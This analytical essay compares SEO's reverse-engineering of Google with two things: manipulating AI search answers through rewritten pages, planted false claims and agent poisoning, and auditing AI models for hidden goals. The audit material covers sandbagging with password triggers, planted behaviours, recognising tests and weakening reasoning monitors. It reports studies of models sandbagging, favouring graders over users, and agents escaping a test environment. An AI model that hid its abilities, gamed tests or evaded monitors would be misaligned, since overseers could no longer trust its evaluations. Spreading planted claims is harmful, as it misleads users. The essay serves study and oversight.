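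How often a brand appeared varied less than its position. Search Engine Land reported that Fishkin left open how many runs a reliable figure needs, but basic statistics gives a rough idea. If a brand appears in 30% of answers, 100 independent runs would measure that share to within about 9 percentage points. To reliably detect an edit that raises the share to 35%, an SEO would need about 1,400 runs before the edit and another 1,400 after it.

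### Familiar methods on new engines

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI products and collected 17,211 citations, much as tool vendors had collected data on search rankings. The 20 most-cited sites received 70.8% of the citations from Wenxin, a product of the Chinese search company Baidu, but only 20.5% of those from DeepSeek.

Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to sites Baidu owns, 13.7 times the share those sites got from the other products. Products from ByteDance and Tencent also favored their owners' sites. Citation counts can't show whether the companies intended this, because a company's search index may simply cover its own sites better.

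SEOs have also tried the invented-word test on AI search. *I invented a fake word to prove you can influence AI search*, a blog post from the vendor LLMrefs, describes a test with "glimmergraftorium". ChatGPT at first correctly answered that no such word existed. The author then published a definition on a personal website and waited a few days for Google to index it. ChatGPT then repeated the definition and cited the page as its only source. As with Reboot Online's invented beauty compound, the page had no competition, so the test shows that one page can be enough to influence ChatGPT's answer when nothing else covers the subject.

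The nearest thing to a leaked ranking document is a product's system prompt, the hidden instructions the company gives the model with each question. Some people try to get the model to output it. An accurate copy would be good evidence of what the company wants from the answers, but it wouldn't show how the instructions affect them. The model's output may also be incomplete or invented, and outsiders rarely have the original to check it against.

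### Do rewritten pages do better?

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) were the first to study the problem formally, in *GEO*. They rewrote pages in several styles, for example by adding statistics or quotations, and reported that this could raise a page's visibility in the answers by up to 40%. They measured visibility mainly by the share of an answer's words that discuss the page.

Puerto and colleagues tested the same styles but measured how early the answer cites the page. Suppose a 200-word answer about running shoes devotes 50 words to a shop's page and cites it third. After the shop rewrites the page, the answer devotes 70 words to it but still cites it third. The shop's visibility has risen by 40% when measured by word count, but its citation position hasn't changed.

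C-SEO Bench covers more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including retail products, news and debates. Only three of 54 comparisons showed a statistically significant improvement, and none of those involved answering questions. Here are some average changes for retail products, in places gained or lost:

| Change | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| More authoritative tone | +0.11 | −0.53 |
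| All the style changes together | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Summary for the model at the top of the page | +0.36 | −0.32 |
| Page moved to first place in the model's input | +2.77 | +1.61 |

The averages hide a lot of variation. On GPT-4o mini, the summary moved 26.2% of the products up and 12.8% down, and didn't move the rest. Adding statistics, one of the styles from the 2023 paper, moved pages in debates down by 0.80 places on average.

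Puerto and colleagues concluded that traditional SEO matters far more than rewriting pages for the model. The last row of the table supports this only indirectly, because they moved the page to the front of the model's input themselves and didn't test whether any SEO technique could get it there. The conclusion also depends on the engine passing pages to the model in the order of its search results. Still, the gap is large enough that an SEO practitioner with limited time should probably work on retrieval first.

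A rewrite that appeals to the model could keep the page from being retrieved. *SAGEO Arena* (2026) notes that most tests can't detect this because they start with a fixed set of pages.

*What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports more encouraging results for AutoGEO, a system that infers an engine's preferences from outside and rewrites pages to suit them. In the paper's tests, AutoGEO consistently beat earlier methods on three datasets. This is compatible with C-SEO Bench, where the earlier methods did poorly and so would be easy to beat. As with the formulas fitted to Google's results, the rules AutoGEO infers may work without being the ones the engine follows.

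Puerto and colleagues found that a method's average gain shrank as more of the competing pages adopted it. As with bought links, the advantage disappears if every competitor has it.

### Model weights, queries and the hidden prompt

Engineers also use the word "weights" for the billions of numbers inside a language model. Someone who has a model's weights can calculate how each small change to a text would affect the output, which is far more access than any SEO ever had to Google. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested how much this access helps. (Aggarwal and colleagues had used the same name for an unrelated set of queries.)

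In each test, a language model ranks a list of seven to ten items, mostly products, from their descriptions. A method may change the description of one item, the target. Nimase and colleagues compared 15 methods on 729 targets and four language models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public. They shuffled each list into ten different orders, because models favor some positions, and took the target's median rank. The score is:

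Rank gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

A target that rises from seventh to fourth in a list of ten scores 3/9, or 0.33.

| Method | Access to the ranking model | Rank gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added text computed from the weights (three methods) | Weights, but not the deployed prompt | 0.013–0.031 | 0–10% |
| Added text written in one attempt | None | 0.053 | 7% |
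| Six strongest rewriting styles | None | 0.079–0.125 | 9–22% |
| Added text improved by trial and error | Queries to the deployed system | 0.179 | 24% |

Access to the model's weights therefore didn't help once the deployed prompt was unknown. The methods that used the weights fitted their text to the model under one set of instructions, and most of the effect disappeared under another. Trial and error avoided this problem because every result reflected the deployed prompt, even though the attacker never read it. In the clearest comparison, between two methods that used the same model to write the added text, feedback raised the gain from 0.053 to 0.179, or from about half a place to 1.6 places in a list of ten.

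Weights may still be useful to an attacker. Someone who had them could also run the trial-and-error search on a private copy, and Nimase and colleagues accept that the weight-based methods might do much better if they were fitted to the deployed prompt or to many prompts at once. The averages also count each of the five datasets equally. Counting every target equally instead raises one weight-based method's average from 0.026 to 0.097, ahead of the weakest of the six rewrites. Trial and error's lead over the best rewriting style was not statistically significant.

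The choice of test mattered even more than the choice of method. Nimase and colleagues rescored texts that had gained 0.25 under the inventors' own evaluation script, and found that they gained only 0.05 under the shared conditions. The two scripts differed in query wording and list layout, among other things, and nobody has worked out which difference caused the drop.

This sensitivity may also explain why Nimase and colleagues' results conflict with C-SEO Bench. Both teams added quotations and ranked the results with GPT-4o mini. Nimase and colleagues measured a gain of 0.071, about 0.6 places in a list of ten, while Puerto and colleagues, in C-SEO Bench, found average changes between −0.19 and +0.06 places.

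The methods ranked in much the same order across language models, but the size of their gains varied. Text found by trial and error on Llama gained 0.187 on Mistral 7B but only 0.096 on GPT-4o mini. An attacker could therefore practice on a public model before approaching a closed one. The search needed an average of 74 rankings per target, and it found text that worked without showing why it worked. An attacker can profit without learning the weights, like a spammer who buys links until a page moves up.

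Nimase and colleagues tested whether another language model could detect descriptions written to influence a ranking system. They set it so that it wrongly flagged 6% of the unedited descriptions. It flagged every text from two of the weight-based methods, whose texts were often garbled. But it flagged only 10% of the rewrites in an authoritative tone, and 22% of the trial-and-error texts when a different model wrote them. None of the attacks was designed to evade detection, so a real attacker might do better.

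### Planted claims

People don't need any of these methods if nobody else has written about a subject. In 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain got ChatGPT and Google to tell users that he could eat more hot dogs than any other tech journalist. He says in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* that it took 20 minutes. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that he was following up a tip that such tools were easy to manipulate.

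In a more worrying case, the researcher Osmanovic Thunström and her colleagues invented an eye condition, bixonimania, and put out fake papers about it. The papers contained statements such as "this entire paper is made up", according to NDTV's *Researchers invented a fake eye condition*. Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity described the condition as real anyway, Futurism reported. ChatGPT described it to the journal Nature as probably made up, then a few days later as real.

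Some scientists also cited the fake papers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake*, so careless reading isn't unique to AI. The chatbots' answers began to change after Osmanovic Thunström posted about the experiment. OpenAI responded that its technology had become "better at providing safe, accurate medical information". That may be true in general, but answers that changed after publicity are weak evidence that chatbots would handle the next invented disease differently.

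Google's broader response to manipulation was to clarify, on May 15, 2026, that its spam policies also cover AI answers in Search, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The change added no new rules for site owners, but Google's definition of spam now includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses", and Google may rank sites that do this lower or remove them. A site owner who cares only about ChatGPT has less to fear from this, and the penalty is awkward to apply when the planted claim is one post on a large forum.

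Some of the harm falls on forums. 404 Media's *It is trivially easy to use Reddit to manipulate AI search* describes companies that sell brand placements on Reddit to change AI answers. One Reddit community, r/biohackers, banned discussion of peptides because it couldn't keep up with inauthentic posts from sellers.

### How well planting works now

The best recent measurements come from Liu and colleagues, who published 27 articles in April 2026 on sites that AI products often cite and where members of the public can post. Each article contained distinctive invented details, so that the team could recognize them in an answer. They then questioned the ten products every day for a week:

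| Subject of the articles | Products that cited them | Answers citing them | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion on an existing topic | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

These percentages overstate how well the method works, because they count only products that cited an article at some point, and only from the day they first did so. Over all products and all seven days, 17.5% of answers cited an article and 7.5% repeated a detail. Planted articles worked best where no other source contradicted them. Liu and colleagues caution that the three subjects differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the examples of the hot dogs, the eye condition and the invented word.

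Where someone publishes matters too. In five further comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site always appeared in AI answers before a matching article on a rarely cited one. The most successful of the rarely cited sites needed 20 articles to appear at all, and 40 articles on a self-hosted site got no citations within a week. Those 40 articles were about real places that other pages already covered, which may explain why they failed when "glimmergraftorium" succeeded on a personal website.

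False claims can also be planted cheaply. Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and within another hour Doubao, ByteDance's AI product, had cited one of them and repeated the invented details. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed. Removing a claim can take longer than planting it. After the team deleted its articles on day 11, Doubao kept citing the invented concept until the experiment ended four days later.

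Planted pages can also mislead products that run many searches and write a long report. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) estimates, from 460 questions about supplements, that one planted page can make such a product recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. The researchers couldn't fully test OpenAI's and Google's own products without putting false medical content on the live web.

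However, Google's AI can cite a company's page without recommending the company. Many companies publish "best of" lists that put their own product first. Lily Ray, a search consultant, checked Google's AI answers to 100 queries about business software and found that when they cited such a list, they left its publisher out of their recommendations 83% of the time (Rijo, 2026, *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*). Ray's firm works in this market, and we don't know how often these companies would be recommended without the lists. If it were 5% of answers, then 17% would be a large increase from one web page.

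Evidence on how well chatbots handle false news is mixed. NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested chatbots on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked them and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Two days earlier, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact (2026) had reported that several models repeated false claims then circulating online. Chatbots may do better with well-known propaganda because they can find corrections. But a model will not necessarily use a good page, since Full Fact got false answers even after publishing its own corrections.

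## Auditing AI models for hidden objectives

Auditors want to know whether an AI model has learned goals or habits that it doesn't reveal when asked. The 2025 survey *AI Deception* lists three ways to look for them: searching the training data, questioning the model, and examining its weights or its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Search engine optimizers studying Google have had to rely almost entirely on the equivalent of questioning.

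Nobody can tell the auditors of a released model whether they have found everything. Researchers therefore practice with auditing games, in which one team trains a model with a concealed property and other teams try to find it. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. A team with the model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it questions did not. One would expect this result from the history of SEO. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

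### Models that hide what they can do

AI companies test models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and choose safeguards based partly on the results. A model that sandbags, meaning it deliberately does badly on these tests, could reach the public with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could catch such a model. The researchers came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the nonprofit FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic.

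A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers that performed well only if their input contained a "password", and the other three were harmless. A blue team of about the same size had to identify the sandbaggers. It had the models' weights but not their training data, and it could compare each model only with one small model it knew to be honest.

The red team trained the sandbaggers to imitate this kind of small model. One question asked how many musical instruments someone owned, given a list that included five trombones and four chairs. The model called Cedar correctly answered 11 when given its password. Without the password, it answered 8, which looks like an ordinary counting mistake. A real small model answered 6.

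The other sandbagger, Oak, hid only its hacking ability. Its password was the indentation in the instructions for using software tools. Oak performed at its full ability when the indent was two spaces and did badly when it was the usual four.

The blue team first spent up to 160 hours of work reading transcripts, varying prompts and using probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's activations. It then got 80 more hours and permission to train the models. These are its estimates of the chance that each model was sandbagging:

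| Model | What it really was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look bigger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one of the five models right before it could train them and two afterward. In its first report, it was wrongly "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get one or none right about 19% of the time, so five models are too few to show that the team's methods were worse than guessing.

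The blue team couldn't tell from the model Cedar's answers whether it was unable to count or had learned not to, much as search engine optimizers couldn't tell whether Google was holding back new sites. The same outside methods mostly worked in an easier trial game, where the red team barely tried to win.

Looking inside the models helped somewhat. Probes correctly pointed to one of the sandbaggers across many tasks, but the double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them.

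Training worked best. Cedar's scores jumped after the blue team trained it on a single correct answer to a test question. Later analysis found that one correct example from the right test restored the full ability of both sandbaggers, but the blue team had run out of time before trying this on Oak's hacking tasks. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so a jump in scores doesn't prove sandbagging.

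A company that only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need that proof, since it can train the model before measuring what it can do. SEOs can change a page and watch how Google responds, but they can't retrain Google's ranking system to reveal what was hidden.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Five models are too few to compare auditing tools fairly, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They chose 14 behaviors, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country, and trained four models to have each one. They planted the behavior by training on either example conversations or documents that described it, and used either a stronger or a weaker method to train the models not to confess.

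The auditor was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the model's behavior and succeeded if any of them was right. The agent always had an ordinary chat with the model, and in most runs it had one extra tool:

| Tool | Needs the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | No | 58.0% |
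| Writing the user's next message, with the same kind of help | No | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of the answer, with the same kind of help | No | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, another auditing agent | No | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

This need not contradict the 2025 game, where the team without inside access failed, because "black-box" covers a range of access. A person using a chat window can't remove the chat format to have the model continue raw text, or choose how its answer begins. For someone limited to a chat window, the relevant figure is 35.5%.

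The helper model accounted for most of the difference in results. Without it, the three methods at the top of the table did no better than ordinary chat. A spammer with hundreds of sites has a similar advantage over a baker with one.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The best tool succeeded on more than 80% of the models trained on documents but, judging by its overall rate, on only about 31% of those trained on example conversations. Tools that read or altered activations helped somewhat with the easier models but often hurt performance on the harder ones. A stronger investigator might make better use of them, because the agent could ignore or misread good evidence that a tool turned up. Readers of the Yandex code had a similar problem with the engineers' labels.

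The success rates are probably too optimistic for real audits. Every model in the collection had something to find, so the agent never had to conclude that a model was harmless, and there was no penalty for nine wrong guesses. An auditor who makes ten guesses about a real model can't count one lucky match as a success, just as an SEO can't with 14,014 leaked attributes. The blue team in the sandbagging game had to clear harmless models as well as catch bad ones, and it made most of its early mistakes on the harmless ones.

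### Whether training data was the key

Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim said that data would reveal things about Google's ranking that documents could not. The auditing games are consistent with a similar view of AI models, but none tests it properly. The team that succeeded in 2025 had the training data, and the blue team that did badly against the sandbagging models did not, but these games also differed in the models, the time allowed and how hard the red team tried to mislead.

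An auditor with access to the training data for Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of models would have had little trouble identifying the planted behaviors. Half of the 6,000 conversations used to plant a behavior demonstrated it, so an auditor who read ten at random would have only about a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing no demonstration. The documents used to train the other models described the behavior explicitly.

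Real training data is much harder to use because nobody has planted the answer in it. If a model quietly steers customers toward one supplier, an auditor who already suspects this can search the training data for the supplier's name and perhaps find a batch of slanted reviews, but without that suspicion the auditor has no obvious word to search for. *AI Deception* describes such searches mainly as a way to trace suspicious behavior back to its source, so someone has to notice the behavior first.

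A rival could use Google's search logs to fit the curves and thresholds of a system it already partly understood. But a language model's training data shows what the developer taught or rewarded, and the model may have learned something else from it.

More questions can partly make up for a lack of inside access, depending on what the auditor wants to know. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model they could see, how many questions they could ask and how much computing power they had. When the auditors measured whether a model treats two groups differently, more questions and computing power helped more than inside access did. More questions make the estimate more precise. If a lender's model approves about half of all applicants, testing 50 from each group measures the gap in approval rates to within about 20 percentage points,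 and testing 5,000 from each narrows that to about 2.

Oak is the opposite case. An auditor could give it thousands of hacking tasks in the usual format, with four-space indents, and get a precise but wrong estimate of what it can do.

Seeing one hidden layer of a language model helped auditors a lot in detecting its lies, and seeing further layers added little. More access didn't always help when the auditor hadn't trained on that kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues note that other methods might do better with the same resources, so their results are a minimum for what auditors could achieve.

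### When a model recognizes the test

Google's ranking system can't detect an experiment unless engineers build in a way to do so, as in the 2012 patent on temporary positions. A language model may learn to detect one without anyone planning it. OpenAI says its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarizes a report in The Decoder. Unrealistic data or odd replies from a simulated tool can reveal that it is a test.

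A clean result is weaker evidence when a model can recognize the test, as *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal, and uses a test that catches 90% of such models and never flags a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 2%. Now suppose that a model with a hidden goal recognizes the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does. If the test still catches it 90% of the time when it doesn't recognize the test, it passes 82% of the time overall, and a pass lowers the auditor's estimate only to 17%.

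The same paper proposes training a probe to tell from a model's activations whether the model is in a test or in real use. If the probe does better than chance, the activations contain information the model could use to behave differently in tests. That is a useful warning, though a model can have this information without changing its behavior.

Auditors can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Companies already use one AI model to review another's reasoning and actions and stop it before it does harm. But written reasoning may be getting less reliable as evidence. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found in tests of unreleased models that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*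 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

The institute had predicted this in May in *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on 25 expert interviews and a review of research. The study concluded that current oversight methods depend on conditions that are likely to weaken unless someone intervenes, and it recommended that developers track and report the changes. SEOs had some similar trouble when Google added learned models, but they never had to consider that the ranking system might behave well because they were watching.

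### There may be no formula to find

The SEOs' task had a definite answer, even if they couldn't reach it, because engineers had made most of Google's signals by hand. A language model's weights come from training, and nobody wrote its goals into them. An auditor might find that the model flatters users in one setting and contradicts them in another, with no simple rule behind both. In the games, the researchers could always check the auditors' answers because they had planted the behavior themselves. If a model's odd behavior arose by accident, two auditors might describe its goal differently and both predict its responses well, just as two formulas with opposite weights can produce the same ranking.

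The four levels of a hidden objective need an addition for AI models, because a model may learn an aim that matches neither the company's purpose for it nor the measures it was trained to score well on. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. As this training went on, the models increasingly favored the preferences of whoever graded them over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. An auditor who read only OpenAI's public statements about how its models should behave would not have predicted this.

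Thousands of SEOs could try things at once, and many soon saw whether a page's ranking had changed. An auditor of a real model usually gets no such feedback. If the auditor clears a model that has a hidden goal, the mistake may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. But a person paid to raise rankings has reason to claim more knowledge than the evidence supports, and an auditor who isn't selling a fix may have less reason to do so.

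AI agents could make up for the shortage of auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 sets of tools on 56 models and ran each combination 16 times, for a total of 11,648 investigations, more than any human team could do. But if all the agents run on the same model, they may share its blind spots, whereas SEOs disagreed with one another.

Auditors also have some advantages over SEOs. They can keep an unchanged copy of a model and ask it the same question a thousand times, which no SEO can do with Google's ranking. They can also read the model's activations or train a copy if the company allows it, so the usefulness of these advantages depends largely on how much access the company gives.

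### What outside evaluators could see in late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a broader pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it their most capable internal models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

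Anthropic went further in October, when it announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The company said it wanted to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

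OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including copies of the model saved along the way and records from OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire will study the internals of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* quote the terms in detail.

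| Evaluator | Access | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access, including internal tools | Anthropic can require some redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
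| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside the company |

OpenAI can also affect when assessors publish. Its September principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but delaying a finding about a model's goals mainly means that people use the model for longer without knowing about the finding.

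Readers may lose more from the restriction on internal models than from the redactions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most serious risks could arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't.

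Conversations with staff are limited too. Apollo can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organizations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that.

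Still, these evaluators have far more than any SEO had from Google. Apollo's and Transluce's right to explain how the restrictions affected their conclusions is especially valuable. An audit report that left out evidence without saying so would be worse than the notes from Kim's call, where black bars at least showed readers where the Justice Department had removed something.

### The case for deeper access, and the objections

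Deeper access lets auditors check the developer as well as the model. In one of Goyal and colleagues' experiments, a dishonest developer gave an auditor the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had submitted. A lender could do this by secretly changing an applicant's details before running the model. Access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting the substitution, and access to the layers nearest the input helped most.

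Access to earlier versions of a model could also help auditors. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company's systems. Apollo says that tests on finished models could not have caught the underlying problem because it arose much earlier in development. An auditor who can compare copies of a model from different stages of training might see when a behavior first appeared, and perhaps what the developer was rewarding at the time. Such a comparison would be a better test of Kim's point about data than any of the games so far.

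Companies' most obvious concern is leaks. Anthropic says some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Goyal and colleagues note that people can copy a model's abilities or extract its training data even through ordinary question-and-answer access, so keeping auditors out doesn't remove the risk. Google raised a similar concern about leaks when it resisted sharing its spam scores with competitors, but a few evaluators working on a company's own equipment are easier to supervise.

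Outside testing has its own risks. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of OpenAI's models, misconfigured a test that was meant to be isolated from the internet, so the models could get online. If anything, that favors testing in a well-secured environment at the developer, but the Hugging Face incident is a reason not to assume that the developer's environment is more secure.

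Gaming is a harder problem. Once a developer knows how auditors look for hidden goals, it can train models to pass, either deliberately or as a side effect of fixing each failure the auditors report. Google's engineers faced the same temptation with raters' grades. The rules of the sandbagging game barred the red team from training its models against the detectors that read activations, because earlier research had shown that such training can fool them. The argument that fighting spam depends on secrecy therefore has some force here, but auditors would have to keep their methods secret from the developer, which is harder when they work on the company's laptop. Auditors could hold back some tests until the end, as researchers do with test data, and publish them after the audit.

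Critics also doubt that embedded evaluators can stay independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such close personal ties would normally have to step aside.

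The objection is strongest when it concerns authority, because OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work there and decides on their requests for more access. A company can use such powers to steer an audit without editing the report. Transluce refuses payment, which removes one kind of pressure but not the wish to be invited back. Still, outside evaluators have published unwelcome findings. NPR cites a recent report that alarmed some people in the field, on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up the development of new models.

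A more independent audit may come with less access. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation after the Hugging Face incident, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. A larger group of auditors with no ties to the company could have asked better questions in public, but without access to the model and its records, they would have had to infer the answers much as SEOs did.
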